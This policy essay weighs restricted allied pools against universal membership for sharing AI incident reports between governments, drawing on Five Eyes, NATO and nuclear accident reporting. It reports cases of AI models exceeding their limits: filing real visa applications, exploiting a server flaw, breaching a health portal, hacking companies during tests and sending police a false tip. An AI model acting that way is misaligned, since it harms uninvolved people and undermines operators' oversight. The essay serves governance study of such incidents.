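# Restricted allied pools or universal membership for sharing AI incident reports between governments

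## What governments would share, and who might be let in

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system causes harm, nearly causes harm, or acts outside the limits its operator set. The company or public body that notices it usually writes an incident report, which it keeps in house or sends to a domestic regulator. In 2026 governments began to discuss sharing these reports with one another. An incident pool is an arrangement for several governments to do this, and its founders have to decide who may join. A restricted allied pool admits only a few states that already trust one another with secrets, such as the five English-speaking countries of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. Universal membership lets any state join, as most United Nations bodies do.

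### What counts as an incident

Governments and researchers have not agreed on what counts as an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident as an event that harmed, or could have harmed, people, property or the environment. An event that could have caused harm but did not is a near miss.

Three US agencies took a different approach in October 2026. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is a voluntary guide from NIST (the federal standards institute), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency). "Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI. The guide defines a "control incident" by what the system did. In such an incident, an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out actions on its own in pursuit of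 a goal, takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator placed on the task or weaken human oversight. The event counts even when it affects nobody outside the company. If an outsider tricked the agent, for example by planting hidden instructions where the agent would encounter them, the guide treats the action as instructed and places the primary cause elsewhere. A control incident therefore originates with the AI system, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident is an attack on a computer system.

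A case from 2026 shows how much the definitions differ. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, was testing a model by having it fill in a practice copy of a US government form. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the practice copy failed to load, and the model found the real form on the State Department's live website and submitted it. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The department processed none of them and found no compromise of its systems. Anthropic informed the department on 8 October and published an account the next day.

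The visa case fits the American definition of a control incident well. By Wei and Heim's test it is probably a near miss, since the applications led to nothing. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a third test, under which an incident is any event that weakens a claim in the developer's "national security case", a document the developer would write before releasing a system. Under that test, whether the visa case counts would depend on whether Anthropic had claimed that its models stay inside their test environments. If each member of a pool kept its own definition, only some would report this case.

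Near misses are the hardest part to agree on. Hoefer wants governments to share them because a series of close calls can reveal a failure that keeps almost happening, whereas an accident reveals only one failure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, is warier. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that many near misses belong in voluntary channels, since broad mandatory triggers would bury serious reports under trivial ones. The Forum's members have an interest in keeping any reporting duty narrow because they would have to comply with it, but their concern about trivial reports is reasonable.

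In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) use eight criteria to decide whether to escalate an incident to other countries for a joint response, send an alert, or do nothing. They escalate incidents involving help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or loss of control by the developer, even before anyone has confirmed harm. A near miss leads to an alert if it exposes a failure that other developers or countries could also suffer. Of the ten cases they tried, five led to escalation and two to alerts. They discarded the other three, including an alleged ricin plot that they label a near miss, so the criteria still need work. The visa case would most likely lead to an alert because, although the harm was trivial, other organisations also test agents on the live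 internet.

### The parts of a report

An incident report can be split into parts, and some parts would do much more damage than others if they leaked. Leakage here means that pooled information reaches someone not entitled to it, through a spy, an insider, a careless member or a member's own laws.

| Part | In the visa case | If it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Bare fact and time | A model under test filed real forms in May and August | Mostly harmless; embarrassing |
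| Harm | 20 incomplete applications, none processed | Harmless, unless it identifies victims |
| Model and developer | A model under test at Anthropic | Commercially sensitive, above all for an unreleased model |
| Cause | The practice form failed to load and the model could reach the live web | Sensitive: it exposes testing methods and invites lawsuits |
| Exploitable weakness | Whatever let an automated agent file on the live site | Dangerous until the owner repairs it |
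| Remedy | Less access to the live web during tests | Usually harmless and widely useful |

Anthropic separated these parts in its own reporting. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) left out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave less detail on each case than it otherwise would have. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency privately. Within hours, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) named the State Department, and a State Department official provided the details of the visa applications. So even though the full report had very few readers, one of the withheld facts became public almost at once. That fact was fairly harmless, but a leak about another case in the same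 account would have been worse. Claude had used a basic flaw in a piece of software to run commands on a server, and anyone who learned which server and which flaw could try the same thing.

Engineers elsewhere learn most from the cause of an incident, but this is also what a company has the most reasons to withhold. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and of what the engineers knew at the time, would help a plaintiff or a prosecutor as much as another safety team. Anthropic also had investors to consider, having filed for a stock-market listing that same month. Remedies are easier to share. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations, a step any other laboratory can copy without knowing any secrets. However, attackers can use an exact description of a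 software fix to find the flaw on machines whose owners have not yet applied it.

### Who receives reports now

Companies already have some duties to report AI incidents to the authorities where they operate, but these duties are patchy. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) sets out the main ones. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. California's SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will set a 72-hour limit from the start of 2027. China has had a narrower duty since 2023, which Wei and Heim describe as requiring companies to report "illegal content".

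These laws set high thresholds. Gomez and colleagues found that both the EU Act and SB 53 mostly require harm to have happened first. SB 53's thresholds include death or serious injury to more than 50 people and property damage above $1 billion. The 20 visa applications fall far short of these thresholds, and according to Fischer and Presta, no escape by an AI agent has yet clearly met the American state definitions.

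No US federal statute clearly requires a report. After the visa case, the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared disclosure a national security obligation for all AI companies and said that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Aydogan notes that the statement named no penalties. The task force then put a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the reporting process for laboratories. The three agencies' guide, published the next day, lists "Notify Government" as the ninth of its ten voluntary practices.

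None of this obliges anyone to tell a foreign government whose systems an AI agent has entered. Fischer and Presta recount that when OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, it waited a month and then wrote to a general public inbox. Australia's membership of the Five Eyes did not help it. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The EU is better placed than Australia because its Act also binds foreign developers. OpenAI reported its agents' break-in at the software platform Hugging Face to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure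 insufficient.

Home governments often know little themselves, which limits what they could pass on. Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July 2026. By Hoefer's account, the company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Rep. Casar's office published a follow-up letter asking Anthropic again whether anyone had seen anomalous activity in its test environments before 23 July, a question the company's first reply had not answered.

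Britain learned of one incident differently, because a government body was running the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute set the model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute published its own report on 4 August, and it no longer leaves internet access on by default in such tests. A British public body and an American company adopted much the same remedy within a few months of each other. Governments could use a pool to share lessons of this kind.

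### Who could join, and with which rights

Membership could be as narrow as two states, such as the United States and Britain. It could also cover five states, as in the Five Eyes, or a whole alliance such as NATO, which has 32 members. An open coalition would be open to more states, because some states start it and any other willing state may join. It may end up with more or fewer members than NATO, but no existing alliance decides who is eligible. The widest option is universal membership, which in the United Nations means 193 states.

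Membership also combines three rights that founders can grant separately. These are the right to submit reports, the right to read them, and the right to vote on admitting members, defining reportable incidents and releasing warnings. Suppose the model had filed its applications on Kenya's visa site. Kenya's officials would hold the server logs, so the pool would want them to submit reports. They would need to read about the remedy and anything concerning their own site, but they would not need the full account of how Anthropic builds its tests or a vote on admitting new members. Domestic reporting already separates these rights. The Frontier Model Forum describes it as typically going one way, from industry to an authority, and a company that files a report gains no right to see its competitors' filings.

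Intelligence services commonly use originator control, which lets whoever supplied a piece of information decide who else may see it. A supplier who will not release the full report can still offer a sanitised version, with sensitive details removed so that more readers can see it. These practices make choosing members less of an all-or-nothing decision than it looks, because a state can be included for some purposes and not others.

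The case for a small pool rests on candour and speed. Developers and governments tell more to readers they trust. Anthropic's conduct in October fits this, as it briefed the White House privately and gave everyone else thinner accounts. The Frontier Model Forum holds that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear a penalty, a lawsuit or the loss of a competitive edge. It runs a small pool itself, in which six companies exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities under an agreement that restricts its use to safety and security. It says the first year brought concrete improvements at member firms but gives no figures. A handful of allies can also act quickly, since they already have secure channels and need few signatures. They might also miss fewer incidents than one would expect. The visa applications, the false police tip, the Medicare breach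 and the British test all involved models from American companies, so a pool that included Washington could in principle have covered every one of them, though it would not cover incidents at Chinese developers.

Supporters of universal membership point out that a model built in California can break into a health portal in Canberra, and that the portal could as easily have been in Nairobi or Jakarta. They want the pool to have reach, meaning the share of states exposed to a danger that it warns, and a five-member pool has very little. They also expect wider membership to improve coverage, meaning the share of relevant incidents that are reported to the pool, because no single party sees everything. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, observe that the developer who first notices stolen weights is unlikely to see the damage that follows, and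 that some state-run influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems. Aviation shows what many reporters can add. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reach the regulator's reporting systems. Most of those reports come through one main system, but at least ten others contribute, and air traffic staff alone supply 7 per cent of the records. Supporters also argue that universal membership gives a pool legitimacy, meaning that states, including outsiders, accept its right to set rules or give warnings. A government that was refused entry has little reason to report its own failures to the members, or to shut down a system because they say it should. Supporters can accept that only a few readers should see the exploitable weakness and still ask why the rest of a report should be restricted. For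 example, readers do not need a security clearance to learn that a model under test should not have a live connection to the web. The flaw that let Claude run commands on a server is a harder case for them, because the details that everyone else running that software needs to repair it are also the details an attacker needs.

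## Five Eyes and NATO: how allied intelligence pools work and leak

Intelligence services faced this dilemma long before AI laboratories did. An intercepted message is useful only if someone acts on it, but acting on it may show the enemy that its codes have been broken. The Five Eyes countries and NATO members have each developed rules for sharing such material, yet a good deal of it has leaked from both groups.

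### How a report travels inside the Five Eyes

The Five Eyes partnership began on 5 March 1946, when Britain and the United States signed what is now called the UKUSA Agreement, which continued their wartime work on signals intelligence (intelligence from intercepted communications). Canada joined in 1948 and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to *International Partnerships* (2023), an inquiry by the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament into how British agencies work with foreign ones. No country has joined since. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, told the committee that the barriers to a sixth member remain "formidable".

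Members share by default. Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* quotes the 1946 pledge that each side would hand over its output "without request and as a matter of routine". A November 1945 draft, released by the NSA, let either side withhold material, but only after telling the other and describing what it was withholding. The heads of the British agencies told the committee that they still share unless they have a specific reason not to.

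The first security rules, *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946), required analysts to mark every page of a report with a code word. CREAM meant that the content came from a deciphered message, and IVORY that it came from studying the traffic itself, such as call signs and radio bearings. Both countries treated CREAM as top secret and IVORY as secret, so recipients knew how carefully to handle each page. The report then went by officer courier, or in ciphers reserved for the purpose, to people who needed it for their work. Their service had to check their background and "indoctrinate" them, which meant telling them where the material came from. Each government kept a complete list of these readers and told the other which departments they worked in and roughly how many there were.

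When a commander who was not on the list needed the facts, an officer rewrote them without the names, times and positions in the original text, so that nobody could trace them to an intercept. This was an early form of the sanitised version. In wartime, a commander who wanted to attack a target the code-breakers had found was supposed to send reconnaissance first, so that the enemy would think the reconnaissance had found it.

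The sharing system is now much larger. Byman (2025), in *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners*, describes joint communication channels, liaison officers posted to one another's agencies and jointly staffed facilities. Members also divide work by region. Australia covers signals in its own region, and the United States does not duplicate the work. When British imagery analysts finish for the day, they hand their task to colleagues in North America, who later pass it to Australia and New Zealand.

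### Originator control in practice

A report still belongs to its supplier after an ally has received it. Under originator control, which British officials call the "control principle", the receiving state may not reveal the information, or that it has it, unless the supplier agrees. A related convention, the third party rule, stops a member from passing one partner's material to another. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) reproduces the terms of a 1961 agreement between Washington and London, which the group obtained through a lawsuit. Under that agreement, the recipient also had to protect the material about as well as the supplier did, use it only for the purpose given, and respect any patents, copyrights or trade secrets in it.

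Suppliers want these assurances because they cannot supervise a foreign ministry or a foreign court. One government argued in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a European Court of Human Rights case, that states might refuse to send information without them. Analysts also want them, because if Washington sends a report to London and Ottawa, and Ottawa passes it to London without naming the source, British analysts may think two services have confirmed the same fact. The British foreign intelligence service, SIS, calls this "circular reporting".

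In 2010 the British Court of Appeal broke the rule by publishing seven short paragraphs, drawn from American intelligence, about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed. Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain, alleged that he was tortured after his arrest in Pakistan and that British officers were complicit, and he wanted documents to support his account. The Foreign Secretary objected to the publication. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament reports that the intelligence relationship with the United States "took a heavy blow" and recovered only when the British government promised to change the law. The judges had acted properly, and the leak came through a member's own laws. The Justice and Security Act 2013 now bars courts from ordering that kind of disclosure.

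The same rule also restricts parliaments. Privacy International points out that some governments count their own oversight bodies as third parties, so an inspector needs a foreign agency's consent to read what that agency sent. The organization thinks agencies rarely give it.

The United States also makes a large exception to the default to share. US officials mark a great deal of material NOFORN, which means no foreign national may see it. Byman found that they often do so when no sensitive source is at stake, partly because an officer who shares too much risks a harsh penalty. In *Beyond NOFORN*, Corbett and Danoy (2022) wanted Washington to drop the marking for Five Eyes staff who already work inside American agencies. One US official told Byman that the computer system rejects about half of all requests to share, for classification reasons that nobody explains.

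### What changes with 32 members

NATO collects little intelligence of its own. Its members send it assessments, and its staff combine them. A typical British contribution starts as a report for British readers. Defence Intelligence, the Ministry of Defence's intelligence arm, disguises the sources, lowers the classification and releases the sanitised version to every member. Officials told a British committee that this takes time. In 2020, Defence Intelligence gave NATO an assessment of Russia's capacity for a strategic nuclear strike. It seldom sends anything that rests on a single source, because a leak could expose an agent or a collection method.

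NATO members hold back intelligence because any one of them might let it leak. The committee notes that a single "weak link" would be enough to cause a leak, and that NATO is one of Russia's main intelligence targets. Byman quotes the scholar Jennifer Sims, who argues that the quality of what a group exchanges generally depends on its least trusted member. He adds that Türkiye and Hungary have cooperated with Russia diplomatically and at times on security, which makes other allies reluctant to share with them. Dempsey (2017), in *NATO's Intelligence Deficit*, likewise blamed the members for the alliance's poor record.

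NATO has tried to fix this several times. General James Jones, then the alliance's top commander, set up an Intelligence Fusion Centre at an air base in England (Gordon, 2017, *Intelligence sharing in NATO*). Members could not at first agree on its name or on establishing it officially, so it began under American sponsorship. NATO activated it as a NATO military body in October 2006, and by 2010 every member except Iceland and Luxembourg had staff there. Each country has a small "national room" outside the main building with a secure line to its capital. An analyst can go there to ask the capital for material that is easier to share, and bring back whatever it allows. The centre sends everything it produces to all members, which Gordon considers an incentive to take part.

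Even so, the old complaints persist. *Information Sharing for Allied Air and Space Operations* (2025), from NATO's lessons-learned centre, JALLC, lists national restrictions, excessive classification and ad hoc requests among the obstacles, and notes that many are familiar from earlier studies. The heads of all 32 members' civilian intelligence services still meet together, as they did in Brussels in November 2025, but more sensitive material is shared in smaller groups. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee described "little clubs within NATO" (openparliament.ca). According to Dempsey, the deepest exchanges took place outside the alliance, between pairs of countries or within the Five Eyes. More recently, the United States has organised a Framework Intelligence Group, which releases material up to the Secret level to 14 states: the Five Eyes, eight other NATO members and Japan.

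The Counter Terrorism Group suggests that a large intelligence pool can share sensitive details if its members stick to one narrow subject and all fear the same threat. It brings together 30 European domestic security services, nearly as many members as NATO has, and was formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to deal with Islamist terrorism. Its members post officers to a joint platform and exchange data on suspects in or near real time. A former head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, credited the group with arrests that no country could have made in time alone, though he was defending his own service's work and the evidence for specific cases is secret.

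### Four leaks

Jeffrey Delisle was a junior Canadian naval officer at an intelligence centre in Halifax. In 2007 he walked into the Russian embassy in Ottawa and offered his services. He copied reports from a shared Five Eyes network and sold them for about 3,000 Canadian dollars a month until his arrest in January 2012. A court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Much of the material he sold came from Canada's allies, but the other four members kept Canada in the partnership.

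Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, did far more damage by giving journalists tens of thousands of files in June 2013, some of which allegedly came from other Five Eyes members. British agencies told the committee of "a severe dip in intelligence output". In November the press used his files to report that Australia had targeted the phone of Indonesia's president, and Indonesia recalled its ambassador and suspended some security cooperation. Even perfect security at home would not have protected Australia from that leak. Yet GCHQ and the NSA kept working together, and the committee found no record of a significant breakdown of trust between them.

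Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computer networks at a base on Cape Cod. He posted secret documents to a Discord chat group, and they reached the wider internet in April 2023. They covered Ukraine's air defences, among other things, and indicated that Washington was spying on South Korea. His superiors had caught him looking at intelligence unrelated to his job but left his access in place. He received 15 years in prison, and the Air Force disciplined 15 others. Some of the documents were marked NOFORN, which barred allied officers from seeing them but did not restrict Teixeira's access.

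NATO's best-known spy case is that of Herman Simm, who ran security at Estonia's defence ministry and was responsible for protecting NATO secrets there. He had worked for Russian intelligence since 1995, nine years before Estonia joined the alliance in 2004. He passed on more than 2,000 pages before the Estonians arrested him in September 2008, and a court sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison. NATO expelled two Russian diplomats. Estonia stayed in the alliance, whose other members needed it. Byman now describes Estonia's intelligence service as superb, with many Russian speakers and a long focus on Russia.

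Simm's case fits the fear that the weakest member will leak fairly well. Snowden's and Teixeira's do not, since both men worked for the United States, the largest and best-funded member. It also has by far the most people with access to secrets. The Director of National Intelligence counted about 5.1 million people eligible for a clearance in October 2013, more than the population of New Zealand. Most of them could not see Five Eyes material, but the chance of a leak rises with the number of readers, and a pool with few members can have many readers. Limiting the pool to the United States and Britain would not have excluded Snowden or Teixeira.

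Four cases are too few to show which country is the most careless. Canada clears far fewer people than the United States, so its one case, Delisle, may represent a higher rate per cleared person than the two American cases. The known cases are also a skewed sample. Snowden and Teixeira were discovered because their documents appeared in public, whereas Delisle spied undetected for more than four years and Simm for about thirteen. Other spies like them may remain undetected. Byman lists serious lapses in all five countries, from the Cambridge spies in Britain to a Chinese cyberattack on New Zealand's government systems in 2021. Each new member also gives a hostile service more officials to try to recruit.

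So a small membership gives some protection, though less than its supporters tend to assume. Founders of an incident pool would probably gain more by limiting who reads each report. A network technician at an air base does not need to know how an AI agent got out of its test environment, even if his country belongs to the pool. The 1946 practice of keeping a list of named readers, and telling partners how many people are on it, would work well for the exploitable parts of an incident report.

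Leaks have rarely broken up an intelligence partnership. Byman concludes that their effects were short-lived in almost all the cases he reviewed, although much of his evidence comes from officials who value these relationships. The partner that contributes the most can apparently be less forgiving. The British committee was struck that Britain stood by Washington after Snowden's leak, which did great harm, while Washington reacted sharply to seven paragraphs in a British judgment.

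### When the main supplier stops

The imbalance is very large. According to a 2017 study that Byman cites, the United States supplied 90 per cent of the intelligence Australia received through the Five Eyes. About half of British Defence Intelligence's source material comes from the United States. By Zerda's figures, New Zealand's security service receives around 170 reports for every one it shares. The smaller members do contribute. The director of GCHQ told the British committee that his agency's intercepts reach the US president's briefing almost daily, but he also said that Britain could not operate in some areas if the Americans walked away.

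New Zealand was partly cut off from allied intelligence over a dispute unrelated to how well it kept secrets. In February 1985 its government turned away an American destroyer, the USS *Buchanan*, because the United States would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States then cut off much of the intelligence it had been sending and ended joint exercises, and in 1986 it suspended its treaty commitment to defend New Zealand. New Zealand stayed in the UKUSA arrangement and kept receiving some signals intelligence. Australia and Britain went on sharing their own material, but the third party rule barred them from passing on American reports to replace what New Zealand had lost. New Zealand built its own satellite interception station at Waihopai, which opened in 1989. According to US diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks published, full cooperation did not return until 2009.

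Ukraine's interruption was shorter and more dangerous. On 5 March 2025, five days after a public row between the American and Ukrainian presidents in the White House, the CIA's director confirmed that the United States had paused intelligence sharing with Kyiv. The company Maxar also blocked Ukrainian users from satellite images it supplied through an American government programme. France said it would keep sharing its own intelligence, and British newspapers reported that Washington had told allies not to pass on American material. The pause ended on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Russian troops advanced quickly in the Kursk region that week, but they had already been gaining ground there and it is hard to say how much the pause contributed. Ukraine belonged to neither pool, so it could not appeal to an agreed default of sharing, though having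 one did not help New Zealand much in 1985.

An incident pool that depended on the United States would have the same weakness. American companies build most of the leading models outside China, and American agencies would hold most of the reports. A dispute over tariffs or the regulation of American technology firms could lead Washington to stop sending them. Originator control would make the loss worse, because Britain could not give Canada the American reports it already had. Allies can reduce this dependence by collecting for themselves, as New Zealand did at Waihopai and as South Korea did when it suspected that Washington was choosing what to show it. For AI incidents, they would need to require foreign developers to report to them, as the EU does.

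### One member's veto

A dispute between two states can also stop exchange between the organisations they belong to. In 2003 NATO and the European Union signed an agreement on protecting classified information so that they could share it. They limited the full arrangement to EU states that belonged to NATO or its Partnership for Peace, a programme for non-members. Cyprus joined the EU in 2004 and belongs to neither. Türkiye, which does not recognise the Republic of Cyprus, blocks it from the partnership and objects to NATO sharing classified information with an EU body on which Cyprus sits. Cyprus has in turn blocked Türkiye's links with the European Defence Agency.

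NATO takes decisions by consensus, so one member can block the other 31. EU and NATO staff have relied on informal contacts and local arrangements. In Kosovo and Afghanistan, EU police missions worked alongside NATO troops without a formal EU-NATO agreement on how to exchange classified information. Staff there found ways to warn each other, but these depended on who was in post at the time.

An incident pool inside NATO could run into this dispute. The EU's AI Office acts for all 27 member states, including Cyprus. If NATO wanted to exchange classified incident reports with it, Türkiye would have grounds to object, for reasons unconnected with AI. The Five Eyes avoid this problem because they can work in any combination of the five. When New Zealand declined to join the others in condemning China's treatment of the Uighurs in 2021, the head of SIS told the British committee that the intelligence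 partnership carried on exactly as before. Founders who want a larger pool could likewise let willing members exchange reports without asking everyone else.

### Reporting one's own failures

The Five Eyes and NATO mostly share intelligence about outsiders, such as Russian missiles, terrorist suspects and Chinese officials. A service that shares this intelligence risks exposing its source, but it also looks competent and gets something in return. A government that shares an AI incident report admits that one of its own companies lost control of a product, and perhaps that its regulator missed the problem. The company's competitors may be based in the countries that receive the report. Sharing by default has lasted in the Five Eyes partly because it seldom embarrasses the country that shares. The same default is unlikely to work as well for AI incident reports.

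The Binyam Mohamed case is the closest the Five Eyes record comes to such a confession. The American material concerned the treatment of a prisoner in American hands and was one of the leaks least useful to an enemy. It still caused more friction between the two governments than Snowden's files did, partly because a court published it deliberately, while Snowden acted alone. But a supplier can plainly use originator control to protect its reputation as well as its sources, and an AI company or its government would be tempted to do the same.

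Sanitising would also remove more useful information from an AI incident report than from an intelligence report. An intelligence officer can usually remove how a service learned something and keep what the reader wants, such as the position of a submarine. With an AI incident, the officer could remove the developer's name and the address of the affected server with little loss. But the cause is sensitive too, and without it the reader learns only that something went wrong at some laboratory.

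The 1946 rules required people to stay silent even after a secret had appeared in the press. An AI safety warning, by contrast, is of little use unless it reaches engineers in private companies, most of whom have no clearance, and they openly change what they do. The Five Eyes countries have already published joint guidance on AI security, but the classified exchange between their intelligence agencies was built for a different purpose.

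Some of the old rules would transfer with little change. Under the 1945 rule, a member may withhold something but must say that it is doing so and roughly what it is. That seems better suited to AI incidents than a promise to share everything, because allies would at least know that an incident had occurred and could press for more. The 1946 regulations also barred officials from giving intelligence to anyone who might use it for commercial gain, and the 1961 agreement protected trade secrets. Companies would want both rules before they let their government show a report to a competitor's government. Common markings would also help. So would a check for circular reporting, since one company may report the same incident to several governments and make it look like several incidents. Byman suggests that allies who do not yet trust each other start with low-risk subjects such as climate security.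 For AI, they could reasonably start with remedies.

Originator control needs larger changes. In an intelligence pool the originator is a state agency, but the facts of an AI incident usually belong to a company first. If the company and its government both had to consent before anyone passed a report on, either could stop a warning. Suppose an American AI agent broke into a hospital network in Nairobi and Washington told only its four partners. Under the usual rule, a British official who read the report could not tell the hospital without Washington's consent. The pool's founders could keep originator control over the technical detail and still let any member warn the victim of the break-in. Privacy International proposes a similar exception for oversight bodies, which would let inspectors in both countries read what their agencies exchange. A supplier would have to accept such exceptions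 before it sent its first report, since it is unlikely to agree to them when the report is about its own mistake.

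## Nuclear accident reporting: open to all states, with restricted files

Nuclear regulators report faults at their own power stations to other governments, including rivals, whereas intelligence allies mostly share information about outsiders. Americans, Russians, Chinese and Iranians can all read the same incident files. This exchange has crossed the main political divides since 1983, but it covers lessons for engineers rather than emergency warnings. A worldwide treaty requiring governments to warn their neighbours of an accident in progress came only after the Soviet Union had failed to do so.

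### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986, and Moscow told no other government. On the morning of 28 April, contamination on a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark power station in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Swedes first suspected their own plant, then traced the wind back to the Soviet Union and asked Moscow, where officials said they knew of no accident. Soviet television admitted the accident that evening in a few sentences.

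Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, proposed an international warning system in a televised speech on 14 May. Diplomats drafted a treaty in about four weeks that summer. The members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear body of the United Nations system, adopted it on 26 September, and it took effect a month later because it needed only three states to join.

The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* obliges a state to give notice only when an accident meets four conditions. The accident must involve a facility or activity on the treaty's list, such as a reactor, a fuel plant or a shipment of radioactive waste. It must release radioactive material, or be likely to. The release must have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one. And it must be large enough that it could matter for radiation safety in another country. The partial meltdown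 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 would probably not have met the last two conditions. The convention does not require states to report near misses.

A state that meets these conditions has to notify the countries at risk and the IAEA "forthwith", though the treaty sets no deadline in hours. The first notice gives the nature, time and place of the accident. A fuller account follows, with the amount, composition and height of the release, the weather, radiation readings, the protective measures taken and a forecast of where the material will go. The state has to explain the cause only where it is relevant to the release across the border, so it can meet its obligations without disclosing its reactor design.

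The IAEA passes the notice to all parties, all its own members and any other state in the path of the release, so the warning also reaches states outside the treaty. It supplies the fuller account on request, and recipients may use the details freely unless the supplier gave them in confidence. The IAEA can pass on the warning without an ally's consent, which originator control could require.

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD group of mostly wealthy democracies, lists 136 parties in *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*: 132 states and four international organisations. They include the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and Iran. Thirty-one parties have a working nuclear power station. North Korea, which also runs reactors, is not a party.

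The treaty's enforcement provisions are weak. The state where an accident happens decides whether the accident meets the four conditions, and the text gives the IAEA no right to inspect and sets no penalty. A dispute can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of both when it joins. Uzbekistan did so in May 2025, according to the page *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* in Verdragenbank, a Dutch government treaty register.

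Weapons accidents were treated separately from the start. The treaty covers any reactor "wherever located", including those on ships and submarines, but its list omits nuclear weapons. Under another article, states may choose to report accidents outside the list. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) each declared, as a political promise, that they would do this for weapons accidents. The omission was probably necessary to get all five to sign.

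Governments use the alert system for much more than disasters. The IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025) counts 35 events that members communicated through it between July 2024 and June 2025, along with more than 220 posts about the situation in Ukraine. In June 2025 the agency also ran a 36-hour exercise simulating an emergency at Romania's Cernavodă plant, and eight countries sent field teams.

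### A public scale and a restricted file

Three more channels carry information that the treaty leaves out. Governments and plant operators chose a different set of readers for each.

| Channel | Who reports | Who can read | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention | Governments, as a duty | States at risk, all parties and all IAEA members | 132 states and four organisations |
| International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) | Governments, by choice | Anyone | Almost 80 states with a national officer; 22 ratings in the year to June 2025 |
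| International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS) | Governments, by choice | Approved users in participating countries | 37 countries in 2022; more than 4,300 reports by 2020 |
| World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) | Plant operators | Member operators | More than 125 members with over 460 reactors |

The IAEA and the NEA developed INES in 1990 so that officials could tell the public how serious an event was. It has seven levels, and each is about ten times as severe as the one below. The IAEA encourages states to share events rated at level 2 or above, and any others that attract international attention. Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only accidents at level 7.

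Most events on the public website are minor. In November 2026 the IAEA site listed 23, including a theft of medical isotopes in Mexico, which the Mexican regulator posted after three days, and a radioactive source that a courier delivered to the wrong address in Aberdeen. Britain posted one worker's radiation dose more than nine months after the event. Governments also rate the severity of their own accidents. Japan rated Fukushima at level 4 on the first day, raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 only after a month. A common scale would still help with AI, where governments do not yet agree on what an incident is, but each published rating would be a government's judgement of its own industry.

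Engineers need much more detail than a number from one to seven, and they get it from the IRS. The NEA set it up in 1978, and the IAEA opened it in 1983 to all its members with a nuclear power programme, according to NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020). Each country appoints a co-ordinator, who decides which events would interest the others. For urgent events, the co-ordinator can send a short preliminary report within a month. The main report describes the event, assesses the danger, analyses the root cause where possible, and lists the repairs and lessons. Unlike the treaty, the system covers near misses and minor faults, because a small fault that keeps returning may be an early sign of a serious one.

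Users receive passwords according to their need to know, and the reports are not public. The NEA and IAEA, which run the system, argue that this restriction "encourages openness within the nuclear community". They offer no comparison with a public system, so this is informed opinion, but it is plausible because the reports describe mistakes by named plants that a newspaper or a plaintiff could use. Outsiders get a somewhat sanitised digest every few years. The digest for 2015 to 2017 sorts 246 reports by theme, attributes 62 per cent of them at least partly to human performance, and does not compare countries.

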